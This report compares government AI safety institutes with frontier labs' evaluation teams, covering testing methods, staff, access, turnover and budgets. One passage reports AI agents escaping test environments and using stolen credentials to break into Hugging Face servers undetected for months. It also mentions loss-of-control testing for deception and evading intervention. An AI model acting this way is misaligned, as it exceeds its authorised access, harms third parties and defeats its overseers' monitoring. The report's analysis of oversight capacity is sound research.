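# Government AI safety institutes and frontier labs' evaluation teams: staff, pay and compute

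## What the institutes and the labs' evaluation teams do, and what an expertise gap means

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests the most capable AI systems and studies their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first two in November 2023. Before then, the companies that train these systems, known as frontier labs, did almost all such testing themselves. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The labs have kept their own evaluation teams, so government and company testers now work on many of the same models, often with similar methods. Whether the government testers have enough expertise depends a good deal on how one defines "enough".

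### What an evaluation is

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. (The model is the trained system behind a product such as ChatGPT; the safeguards are the training and filters that should make it refuse dangerous requests.)

Cyber security gives the simplest example. Testers build a small imitation of a company's computer network, cut it off from the internet, leave outdated software on one server, and hide a line of secret text in a file on that server. They give the model a command line and tell it to find the text. If the model produces the text, it got in, so the testers don't have to judge the quality of its answer. Models do something slightly different on each run, so the testers repeat the exercise, say fifty times, and report the share of runs that succeeded.

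That share depends on the testers as well as on the model. With poor tools and a short time limit, a model may fail a task it could otherwise finish. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the policy paper that set out the new body's job, lists among the institute's research problems an "evaluation-capability gap", in which evaluators underestimate what a system can do. Expertise matters here in large part because an unskilled team will tend to err towards concluding that the model is harmless.

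Testers can also use scores on cyber tasks to compare models. The UK institute, now called the AI Security Institute, found that two recent models whose weights anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 it had measured a lag of six to ten months.

In biology, the usual worry is what a person could do with a model's help, which testers can't measure by having the model find a hidden line of text. They want to know the "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) defines as the assistance a model gives beyond what the user already knows. In a simple uplift trial, testers might recruit people with no laboratory training and split them at random into two groups. Everyone writes a plan for making and purifying a harmless protein,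 one group with the model and the other with ordinary web search. Biologists grade the plans without knowing who had the model. If the search group averages 40 points out of 100 and the model group 65, the uplift is 25 points. A harmless protein can stand in for a dangerous one to some extent because much of the procedure is the same.

Trials like that are slow, and written exams are a cheaper substitute. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, worked with the US institute on an exam of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. According to FedScoop, Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They typically got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Even when models recognised that a question might have a harmful use, they still answered in most cases, which reflects their safeguards rather than their knowledge. An exam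 is weaker evidence of uplift than a trial because it measures what the model knows, not what a novice could do with the answers. The methods are still unsettled. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses the US institute, is taking public comments on a draft guide to evaluating uplift until 22 February 2027.

The UK government originally listed four areas: misuse by criminals or weapon makers, harms to society such as manipulation and bias, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control. Loss of control here means a system's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or get around attempts to intervene.

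Pre-deployment testing is evaluation before a model's public release, while the developer can still fix a weakness or hold the model back. A lab's evaluation team tests the lab's own models, and the lab usually publishes the results in a system card, a document released with the model that may also report outside testers' findings. The institutes need the lab to give them access to a model. NIST explained in a May 2026 release, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. With the usual safeguards in place, a refusal could hide a dangerous ability. CAISI, the US institute, had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased.

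### Why a government would want its own testers

The labs already do this work, so funding it again with public money needs a justification. The UK government's case in 2023 began with the fact that neither governments nor anyone else outside the companies could verify the results of the labs' evaluations. Only a few private organisations were evaluating the most advanced systems, mostly inside the companies themselves. The companies also had no common standard of quality, and a company's testers work under commercial pressure.

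These are good reasons for having outside testers, but the testers needn't be civil servants, since a university group or a private auditor could do the work if the labs gave them access. The argument for government testers is that finding out whether a model would help someone build a weapon requires knowing which steps are hard, and states keep much of that knowledge classified. The UK government gave this reason when it argued that only governments could run such evaluations. The American agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and NIST reports that specialists from across the government give regular feedback through a joint taskforce.

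Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, gave FedScoop another reason: models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, as a student might memorise a leaked exam, so a government needs questions that no model has seen. Fenkell has a commercial interest, since Scale builds such tests, but his point applies to any tester.

Governments also wanted people on staff who understood the technology. *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) was the first progress report of the UK government team that became the UK institute. Its passage on recruiting researchers began with a remark by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, on the state's weak expertise in frontier AI.

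A government's test is not conclusive. The UK government conceded at the start that evaluations might not reveal the full limits of a system's capabilities, and that the institute would not declare any system "safe". It hoped for an early warning system and better-informed decisions, a more modest aim that a smaller organisation could plausibly meet.

### Founding and names

The UK institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, whose launch Infosecurity Magazine (2023) dates to April 2023. The government later renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, a minister's letter to a House of Lords committee, Michelle Donelan (2023) reported that the prime minister had announced an AI Safety Institute on 26 October. The institute launched on 2 November 2023, at the end of the international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Prime Minister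 launches new AI Safety Institute* presented it as putting the taskforce "on a permanent footing". In its third progress report, almost eight months into the team's existence, the institute announced that it had begun pre-deployment testing. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle (2025), by then the responsible minister, renamed it the AI Security Institute to reflect a focus on risks with security implications. It kept the initials AISI and remains part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

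The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute on 1 November 2023, in the same week as President Biden's executive order on AI. It placed the institute under NIST and gave it the job of evaluating the most advanced models (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2023). On 3 June 2025, under President Trump, the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

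The latest change followed an order Trump signed on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence". The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as "ushering in super intelligence". By 12 October the institute had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83* that the administration uses "super intelligence" to refer broadly to AI, so the new term doesn't mean that the institute tests a different kind of system.

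Other countries followed the same path, Singapore among the earliest, as the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* records.

### Testing by agreement

Neither institute can license a model or forbid its release. The UK government wrote in 2023 that its institute "is not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. In the United States, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* directs the institute to make "voluntary agreements" with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of national security risks, focusing on cyber security, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

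The American institute made its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, the institute had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Six companies signed a broader White House accord, also voluntary, on 29 September 2026.

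A lab can decline to hand over a model, or can offer testers less time with it than they want. Labs have reasons to cooperate, because they get free testing from people with security knowledge they may lack, and they stay on good terms with a government that could regulate them. But an institute's access to models still depends partly on the labs' goodwill, however able its staff are.

### The parts of an expertise gap

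"Expertise gap" is a loose phrase. No single number can measure how well a team understands frontier AI. One can measure six things that such understanding depends on, though each figure can mislead in its own way.

| Part of the gap | What to count | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Yearly spending on testing and research | A total budget may include grants and policy work |
| Staff | Number of technical staff, and their experience at labs or in research | Headcounts can mix testers with support staff |
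| Pay | Total yearly pay for comparable jobs | Lab pay often includes shares, whose value swings |
| Compute | Computing power available for running tests | Priority on a shared machine differs from owning one |
| Access | Which version of a model testers get, how early and for how long | Terms can vary from one release to the next |
| Retention | Share of technical staff who leave each year | One senior departure may cost more than several junior ones |

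The UK's AI Security Institute advertises more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, priority use of national supercomputers, pre-deployment access to leading models, and senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These resources are respectable, but a well-funded, well-staffed institute could still design bad tests, so its published results have to count as evidence too.

Access differs from the other five parts because a government can't simply buy it. With enough money and political will, it could raise salaries or order more chips, but under voluntary agreements it can't make a lab deliver a model a month earlier.

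### Three standards for closing it

People who ask whether the institutes have closed the gap may have any of three standards in mind.

Parity means having as many good people and as much compute as a lab, and the same ability to follow a model closely through its development. Ability to check is a lower bar, which means having enough capacity to confirm or refute a lab's safety claims. Durability means keeping that capacity through a change of government or policy.

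An invented case shows how the first two can differ. A lab with 60 people in its evaluation team reports that its new model cannot break into an up-to-date office network without human help, and that it failed in all 400 attempts on ten test networks. The institute has eight people working on cyber security and gets the model for two weeks. They build a network the lab has never seen, and the model breaks into it in three of 50 attempts.

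Eight people have shown that the lab's claim is false. They could not have done the lab's job, because they lacked both the staff to build ten networks and the compute for 400 runs. The institute falls far short of parity with the lab, but it met the standard of being able to check this claim.

If all 50 attempts had failed, that would be only weak evidence that the model couldn't break in. If the model's true success rate were 2% per attempt, and the attempts were independent, the chance of 50 straight failures would be 0.98^50, or about 36%. The institute would need about 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Even then, it would have to trust that its tools got the best out of the model. One break-in is enough to refute a claim that a model can't do something, but confirming the claim takes a long and skilful search. A small institute may therefore be good at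 exposing false claims that a model is safe, but poor at showing that a model is safe.

Size doesn't guarantee that an institute can check a lab's claims, either. An institute with 60 excellent testers but no access before release couldn't usefully assess a model until the public had it. Some claims also can't be checked by testing the model. If a lab says it monitors accounts for signs of misuse, an outsider needs to see the lab's records to verify that, however much compute the outsider has.

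Durability is whether either kind of capacity lasts. Both institutes have already been through a change of ruling party. A Conservative government founded the British one and a Labour government inherited it, while the American one passed from Biden to Trump. Both new governments kept their institute and renamed it. But an institute can survive and still lose capacity. If five of the eight testers in the invented case resigned after an election, the institute would still have its budget and a copy of its test network, but the three who stayed might not be able to rebuild that network in time for the next model.

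## The labs' evaluation teams: size, tasks and inside knowledge

Anthropic's evaluation team had about 15 people in September 2025, compared with 60 at the lab in that invented case. The team's main advantage over outside testers is access to the model and to the people who made it. The labs still bring in outsiders for some of the work.

### Who tests the models

Anthropic calls its evaluation team the Frontier Red Team. In computer security, a red team attacks its own organisation to find weak points. The team had 11 people by December 2024, according to Schechner in the *Wall Street Journal*, and about 15 researchers in September 2025, according to Goldman (2025) in *Inside the Anthropic ‘Red Team’ tasked with breaking its AI models*. Logan Graham has led it since November 2022, according to the CV he gave to a committee of the US House of Representatives (Graham, 2025), and Fox Business'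 *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards* still named him as its head in 2026. He has a doctorate in machine learning and spent two years advising the British prime minister on science and technology. He told Goldman that the quality he most wants is "craftiness", and his team includes a bioengineer, three physicists and a former US Air Force captain with a doctorate in computer engineering.

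The team runs thousands of tests in biology, cyber security and autonomy (what a model can do on its own). Anthropic uses the results in its responsible scaling policy, a set of rules under which it adds protections as its models become more dangerous. In 2025, for example, the team's assessments led Anthropic to release Claude Opus 4 under a stricter safety level than any earlier model, a step the company described as precautionary. It tightened security around the model's weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy it) and added filters to block questions about building chemical or nuclear weapons.

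The Frontier Red Team is only part of Anthropic's safety staff. A separate safeguards team works on getting Claude to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page also lists groups for alignment (keeping models honest and harmless) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them). Comparing the red team's 15 people with the UK institute's 100 or more technical staff therefore doesn't show that the government has the bigger operation, because the British figure includes people who study safeguards and loss of control. A fair comparison would add part of Anthropic's other teams.

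Goldman found that the red team, unlike its counterparts elsewhere, was explicitly responsible for publicising its findings. It sat in the policy division under Jack Clark, one of the company's founders. Anthropic has since moved it into the Anthropic Institute, an in-house research group that Clark also leads. The Institute also includes the company's economists and a team that studies AI's effects on society. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches internal think tank to study AI's impact on society* puts the total staff of the three teams at about 30. If the red team still had 15 members, it would make up about half.

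At OpenAI, the Preparedness team did this work for years. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations*, a job advert, describes a wider role than Anthropic's red team has: measuring what models can do, keeping safeguards and security adequate to extreme threats, and maintaining the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. Whether the team still exists is disputed. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it at the end of July 2026, and The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story. OpenAI then told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said it had research leaders for cyber security, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

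The two accounts mostly agree that different senior people are now responsible for different risks, but they disagree about whether those people still form a team. The Next Web laid out a case for each arrangement. A central team can end up filing warnings that nobody acts on, and moving testers closer to the engineers may help. But when the work is split by subject, no single group sees all of it, and it's harder to say afterwards who should have raised the alarm. One piece of evidence since then favours OpenAI. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that in late September the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, in Jain's words, it "didn't quite meet the bar". So the new arrangement can stop a release, at least when the company's leaders agree.

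Google DeepMind also runs its own safety evaluations. According to Goldman, its red team, like OpenAI's, is closer to technical security and research than Anthropic's is. Goldman doesn't name a leader or give a headcount, so a comparison of team sizes has to rely heavily on figures for Anthropic.

### Estimating a team's size

OpenAI gave no headcount when it denied disbanding the Preparedness team. Outsiders have to estimate the number, and the available methods are rough. Counting LinkedIn profiles that mention the team misses people without a profile and includes some who have left. The names credited in a system card may include colleagues who helped only briefly. Job adverts show that a lab is hiring for a team but reveal little about its current size.

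Contractors also make the teams harder to count. Anthropic worked with an outside firm, Pattern Labs, on the cyber evaluations of its Claude 4 models, so a count of everyone who tested those models would include people Anthropic never employed. An accurate count for the same testing effort could be 15 people or several times that number, depending on whether it included the safeguards team and the contractors.

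### What an insider can see

IT Brief UK notes that developers know things about their models that outside groups don't, including details of safety testing and how the models behave under stress. A lab's evaluation team might, for instance, want to know how good a model is at breaking into computer networks.

The team can start before the model is finished. Labs save copies of a model as they train it, and the testers can run the same 50 break-in attempts on each month's copy. If the copies succeed once, then four times, then 15 times, the testers know the ability is rising fast. An outsider who receives only the finished model sees 15 successes in 50 and can't tell whether the ability is still rising or has levelled off. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced in August 2026 that the company had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model,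 Astra, might meet the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber security. OpenAI's staff had that evidence while the model was still in development.

A lab's team can also test any of these copies without safeguards. The US institute often gets such versions too, but it has to ask for them and usually gets the ones the lab has chosen to prepare. The lab's team can compare versions with and without safeguards at each stage, which shows how much of the danger the safeguards remove.

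The labs' teams can also read the model's reasoning and the logs of each run. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often hide the full text from customers. In the example, the finished model failed 35 times, but its reasoning might show that in 20 of those runs it had found a way in, then gave up because the testers' scanning software crashed. The testers would fix the software and run the test again, and the score might double. An outsider who saw only the final answers would record 35 failures and might conclude that the model was fairly harmless. This is another case of the evaluation-capability gap, caused here by a lack of information rather than skill.

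Labs also have records of what customers do with their models. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched the users' behaviour to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Account records show what people have tried, which evaluators can't learn by testing what a model could do for a criminal in a simulated network. The sample covers only people whom Anthropic caught, which limits what insiders can learn from it too.

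Training details help to explain a score. If the model does well on an exam, an insider can search the training data for the exam questions. If it does badly at biology, an insider may know that the lab left out virology papers, and that someone who stole the weights could undo this protection by training the model on them. Outsiders can partly make up for lacking these details by using secret tests of the kind Fenkell wanted, so insiders probably gain less from training details than from early copies or logs. Clark told Goldman that the red team also relies on unpublished cyber tests.

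The last advantage is time, although insiders can run short of it too. Hvylya's *A bioweapons scare in a hotel room* retells an episode from a TIME investigation. In February 2025, five members of the red team were at a conference in California when they received results from a controlled trial suggesting that a forthcoming Claude model could help terrorists make biological weapons. They went back to a hotel room and worked through the data for hours. They still weren't sure whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 10 days. An outside tester might have reached the same uncertain result, but would have had to persuade the company to wait.

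A tester who left Anthropic for a government institute would keep their skills but lose most of this access, so hiring from the labs can close only part of the gap.

### Turnover since 2025

Anthropic's red team has had one leader since 2022, while OpenAI's equivalent, Preparedness, has had several. The newsletter Obsolete reported that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela had stepped down as head of Preparedness some weeks before its report. He had announced on LinkedIn that he was now an "intern" on a team working on healthcare. Fortune's *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness'* (2025) reported in December that the company was advertising the job at about $550,000 a year. OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026, and he ran Preparedness for around five months before moving to work on the implications of self-improving AI.

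The layer above changed at the same time. Johannes Heidecke had been head of safety systems since 2024, with a remit that included the preparedness evaluations. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, reported in July that Heidecke was leaving and that OpenAI was merging its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president. Jain took over Heidecke's job, at first as interim head. It was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader. Two of its other safety groups, superalignment and AGI readiness, had already gone. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people across most mental work.)

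OpenAI probably lost some continuity through these changes, since a new head needs time to learn which tests to trust. But most of the people involved moved within the company or to a rival, so the industry kept their expertise. Scandinaro's move, for example, took a specialist from one lab to another and added nobody to governments' staff.

Press reports on "safety" departures often concern people outside the evaluation teams. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026, warning that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, writes that Coxon did research at both companies for three years but doesn't say that he tested models for dangerous capabilities. His resignation is evidence about morale but only weak evidence about the capacity to run tests. Calculating a turnover rate would require the size of each team at the start of the year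 and the number of people who left. In a team of 15, one resignation is about 7% of the staff, so even a correct rate would vary a lot from year to year.

### Where the labs rely on outsiders

The labs have plenty of people who understand how models work, but less expertise in some of the subjects where models could be dangerous. Nuclear weapons are the clearest case, because much of the knowledge is classified. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US Department of Energy agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, to test whether its models could reveal sensitive nuclear information. Goldman says the models could not. The company and the agency then built a tool that flags potentially dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

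Outsiders can also find mistakes in a lab's reasoning. METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the dangers of AI that automates research and development. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it did not think the report "adequately supports its conclusion". Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its models, which METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. METR's own earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic's conclusion could still be true, so the criticism doesn't show that the models were dangerous. But METR usefully checked the lab's work with less information than the lab had, which is what the second of the three standards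 requires.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. At OpenAI, a group of AI agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to get information they needed for a task. The Next Web reported that the breakout went undetected for months. OpenAI had full access to its logs during that time, so access to information clearly isn't enough if nobody reads it or knows what to look for. Both companies paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that he didn't think a safe and effective method of testing such systems existed. If he's right, even an institute that matched the labs in every respect would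 be short of expertise.

OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, presumably in part because few people would have trusted the company's own account. It has also promised to let third-party safety monitors work inside the company. Anthropic appears to be moving in the same direction. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's share-sale documents to mean that it accepts "embedded evaluators" whether or not its rivals do. The OpenAI Foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, a senior technical adviser at the US institute, to its board, which oversees safety across OpenAI, and to the board's safety committee.

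These arrangements depend on staff who are free to talk to the visitors. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both accounts. OpenAI said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, and added that talking to METR was his job. The public record doesn't settle who is right, but either way, employees who have to decide how much to tell an outside investigator now have a reason to say less.

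## How much money the institutes have

In 2026 the UK institute's budget was between five and nine times that of the US institute. The range is wide because people count different years and kinds of money. Each government can decide how much money to give its institute, unlike access to models, so the budgets are a reasonable guide to how much each government wants its own testers.

### Kinds of money

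A launch sum is a one-off amount to set up an organisation, while an annual budget covers one financial year, which runs from April to March for the British government and from October to September for the American one. A launch sum of £100 million that has to last two years averages £50 million a year, which is less than an annual budget of £60 million.

The US Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorisation permits an agency to spend up to a set sum, and an appropriation provides the money. If Congress authorised $100 million a year for the US institute but appropriated $10 million, the institute would have $10 million. The president also sends Congress a budget request each year, but Congress doesn't have to follow it.

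A loan raises what an agency can spend for a year or two, and the agency normally has to repay it. Gifts in kind are goods or services rather than cash. In a large example from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new British AI Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in model credits, which are prepaid use of their models. That is more than the UK institute's planned budget for three years. But the lab is separate from the institute, it can't pay salaries with credits, and the credits probably cost the two companies less than their face value.

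### The British budget

The British government started its 2023 taskforce with £100 million. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, lists the same sum as the UK institute's initial funding. It's hard to tell how quickly the money was spent, because the institute's parent department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it no separate line in its research accounts for 2024/25. DSIT explained that the institute "was established at the start of 2025-26", although it had by then been testing models for more than a year. If the £100 million was spent evenly and lasted until March 2025, spending was about £50 million a year.

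DSIT allocated the institute £66 million for 2025/26 and later raised this to £69 million. DSIT (2026) planned to spend £60 million in 2026/27, 13% less, "in line with the Spending Review settlement". The Spending Review of June 2025 had set budgets for several years ahead, and Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported the institute's share as £240 million. DSIT's yearly plans divide this into £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. With inflation at 2% a year, the 2029/30 budget would buy about as much as £57 million does in 2026/27.

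The £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute advertises on its website is its original allocation for 2025/26, about 10% more than the plan for 2026/27 before the autumn Budget. The institute spends some of its money on outside researchers rather than testing, partly through the Alignment Project. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, describes the project as a consortium distributing up to £27 million. Other funders contribute to that sum, so it doesn't all come from the institute's budget.

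On 24 October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced an additional £120 million for the institute. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) confirmed four days later that the money was in the Budget, as part of an AI package of more than £700 million. The package also funds related work elsewhere, including £40 million for a new National Agentic Security Unit to detect and respond to AI systems that operate outside their intended controls.

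HM Treasury did not say over how many years the institute will receive the £120 million, although it gave a yearly figure for a different item in the same announcement (£10 million a year to study AI's effects on jobs). If the money covers the three financial years from April 2027 to March 2030, it would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If it were all for one year, that year's budget would be £180 million. A longer period seems more likely, because an organisation used to spending £60 million a year would struggle to triple its spending at once. Under either reading, the total for the four years to March 2030 would rise from £240 million to £360 million, provided that the new money is on top of the old plan and all of it falls within those years.

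The institute also faces some administrative risk, because Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband its parent department and create a larger one for business, innovation, science and trade. Computer Weekly reported that Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, expected the reorganisation to take 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and wanted reassurance that the institute could keep up its momentum. The October announcement is fairly good evidence that the institute hasn't lost the government's support.

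### The American budget

For fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the US institute, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The institute also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, adds half the loan to the appropriation to put the US institute's funding for the year at about $15 million.

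For fiscal 2027 the administration asked for $27 million, made up of an $11 million base and $16 million for faster testing of frontier systems, evaluations of Chinese models, and assessments of AI progress in the United States and abroad. IFP points out that officials wrote the request before the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks without human help.

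On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the institute into law and authorise $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the institute needed. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, citing two people familiar with the talks, attributes the lower figure to a House rule that keeps bills from allocating an agency more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. Both explanations may be true. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he also favoured a higher figure and would work with the sponsors on it.

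Obernolte also withdrew an amendment that would have removed the bill's cap on how many "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. If the cap stays, the institute might not be able to hire many more testers even with more money.

After the committee vote, the full House and the Senate would still have to pass the bill, and Congress would have to appropriate the money separately. On 8 November 2026, more than five weeks into fiscal 2027, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, still put the institute's allocation at $10 million a year. Neither the $27 million request nor the House bill seems to have raised it by then. Members of Congress had started asking in August why the institute no longer published its reports, and OpenAI, whose models it tests, had urged policymakers to give it more money.

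| Period | Institute | Sum | Kind of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | UK | £100 million | Launch sum |
| 2025/26 | UK | £69 million, at first £66 million | Annual budget |
| 2026/27 to 2029/30 | UK | £60 million a year | Planned annual budget |
| Announced October 2026 | UK | £120 million | Addition, with no period given |
| Fiscal 2025 and 2026 | US | $10 million in all | Loan |
| Fiscal 2026 | US | Up to $10 million | Appropriation |
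| Fiscal 2027 | US | $27 million | President's request |
| Fiscal 2027 to 2032 | US | $20 million a year | Authorisation in a House bill |
| Proposed June 2026 | US | $100 million a year | Withdrawn amendment to that bill |

The administration could also find money without waiting for Congress. IFP estimates that NIST's leaders have discretion over roughly 70% of its main research account of about $1.1 billion, or $770 million. Raising the institute's budget from $15 million to the requested $27 million would take less than 2% of that discretionary money. NIST's other laboratories would presumably object to paying for it, but the institute's small budget is partly a choice by the Commerce Department and NIST.

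Another idea is a nonprofit NIST Foundation, which the proposed EPIC Act would create. It could take money from industry and charities, and might pay for things like fellowships that a federal agency finds hard to fund. If frontier labs donated, though, the institute would depend on money from companies whose claims it is supposed to check.

### Why the published ratios differ

The UK institute's budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the American institute's funding.

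Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, or about $1.34 to the pound. At that rate, the £60 million planned for 2026/27 is $80.5 million, eight times $10 million. The older British figure of £66 million is $88.6 million, 5.9 times $15 million. The ratios probably differ because one divides the current British budget by the appropriation alone, while the other divides the advertised British budget by the appropriation plus a year's share of the loan.

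Each figure was reasonable for its date. Transformer's was for fiscal 2026, when the institute still had the loan. By November the two-year loan had ended, so $10 million was the better figure. The 2025 FAS memo's "roughly one-tenth" is also based on $10 million a year.

The October funding will probably increase the ratio again. A British budget of £100 million would be about $134 million, or 13 times the present American allocation. If Congress granted the full $27 million, the British budget would be about five times the American one.

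IFP also estimates that the US institute would get $850 million a year if the United States spent as large a share of its budget on it as Britain spends on its own institute. That looks too high. British public spending is roughly £1.3 trillion a year and US federal spending roughly $7 trillion, so the same share as the British institute's £66 million would be about $350 million. Even that is more than 20 times what the US institute had in fiscal 2026.

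### What an adequate budget would be

IFP tried to calculate how much money the institute's work requires, which comparisons with Britain don't show. It based the calculation on the tasks that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gives the institute.

The calculation starts with the cost of one employee, about $350,000. This is an assumed salary of $195,200, the top of the standard federal scale in Washington in 2025, multiplied by 1.8 to cover the other costs of employing someone at NIST.

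The teams cost $52 million a year, enough for about 148 people. Of that, $24.6 million goes to developing evaluations and standards, $13.7 million to monitoring AI progress and running the evaluations, $10.2 million to sharing findings and working on international standards, and $3.5 million to bringing frontier expertise into government.

IFP then adds about one leader or support worker for every six to ten technical staff, and a 10% buffer for other overheads. It adds 10% of that base for contracts and grants and 8% for compute. Applying these rules to the $52 million gives 163 to 173 people and a total of $74 million to $79 million. IFP's own total for what it calls an "equipped" institute is up to $84 million, a difference small enough to come from the approximate ratios.

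With every share included, each employee costs about $456,000 a year ($195,200 × 1.8 × 1.1 × 1.18). The staff numbers below are the sums under discussion in Washington divided by that cost. They are rough estimates of how many people each sum could support, and the actual headcount may differ.

| Yearly sum | Where it comes from | Staff it could support |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Appropriation for fiscal 2026 | 22 |
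| $15 million | The same, plus a year's share of the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | House bill | 44 |
| $26 million | IFP's "limited" institute | 57 |
| $27 million | Request for fiscal 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's "equipped" institute | 184 |
| $100 million | Withdrawn amendment | 219 |

The limited institute would test new American and foreign models for core risks such as weapons and cyberattacks, and would write basic standards. It would do little with the intelligence agencies or foreign governments. The equipped institute would test more often and more widely, and could help guide what the intelligence agencies collect on foreign AI projects. The administration's request for 2027 is close to the cost of the limited institute.

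IFP assumes one salary for everybody, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates that of senior researchers, who would need more than the standard federal scale allows. It also expects an evaluation to run for many years before it needs a major update, freeing the people who built it for other work. I would be surprised if that held for most tests of dangerous capabilities, since users learn very little from a test once every new model passes it.

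If the tests wear out faster than that, the builders will have to keep building and the yearly cost will be higher.

The FAS memo proposes an enlarged institute with 80 to 150 technical staff, which would cost $67 million to $155 million a year, plus $155 million to $275 million to set up. IFP's plan would cost $84 million a year, with no equivalent set-up costs. The FAS plan includes a computing facility secure enough to keep foreign intelligence services from stealing a model's weights, while IFP's sets aside only about $5.7 million a year for compute. Over five years, the FAS plan would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion, compared with $420 million for IFP's.

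Both estimates come from people who want the institute to grow. IFP also checked its estimate against the UK institute's staffing, so it isn't surprising that $84 million is close to the British budget of about $80 million. Their agreement is weak evidence that either figure is right.

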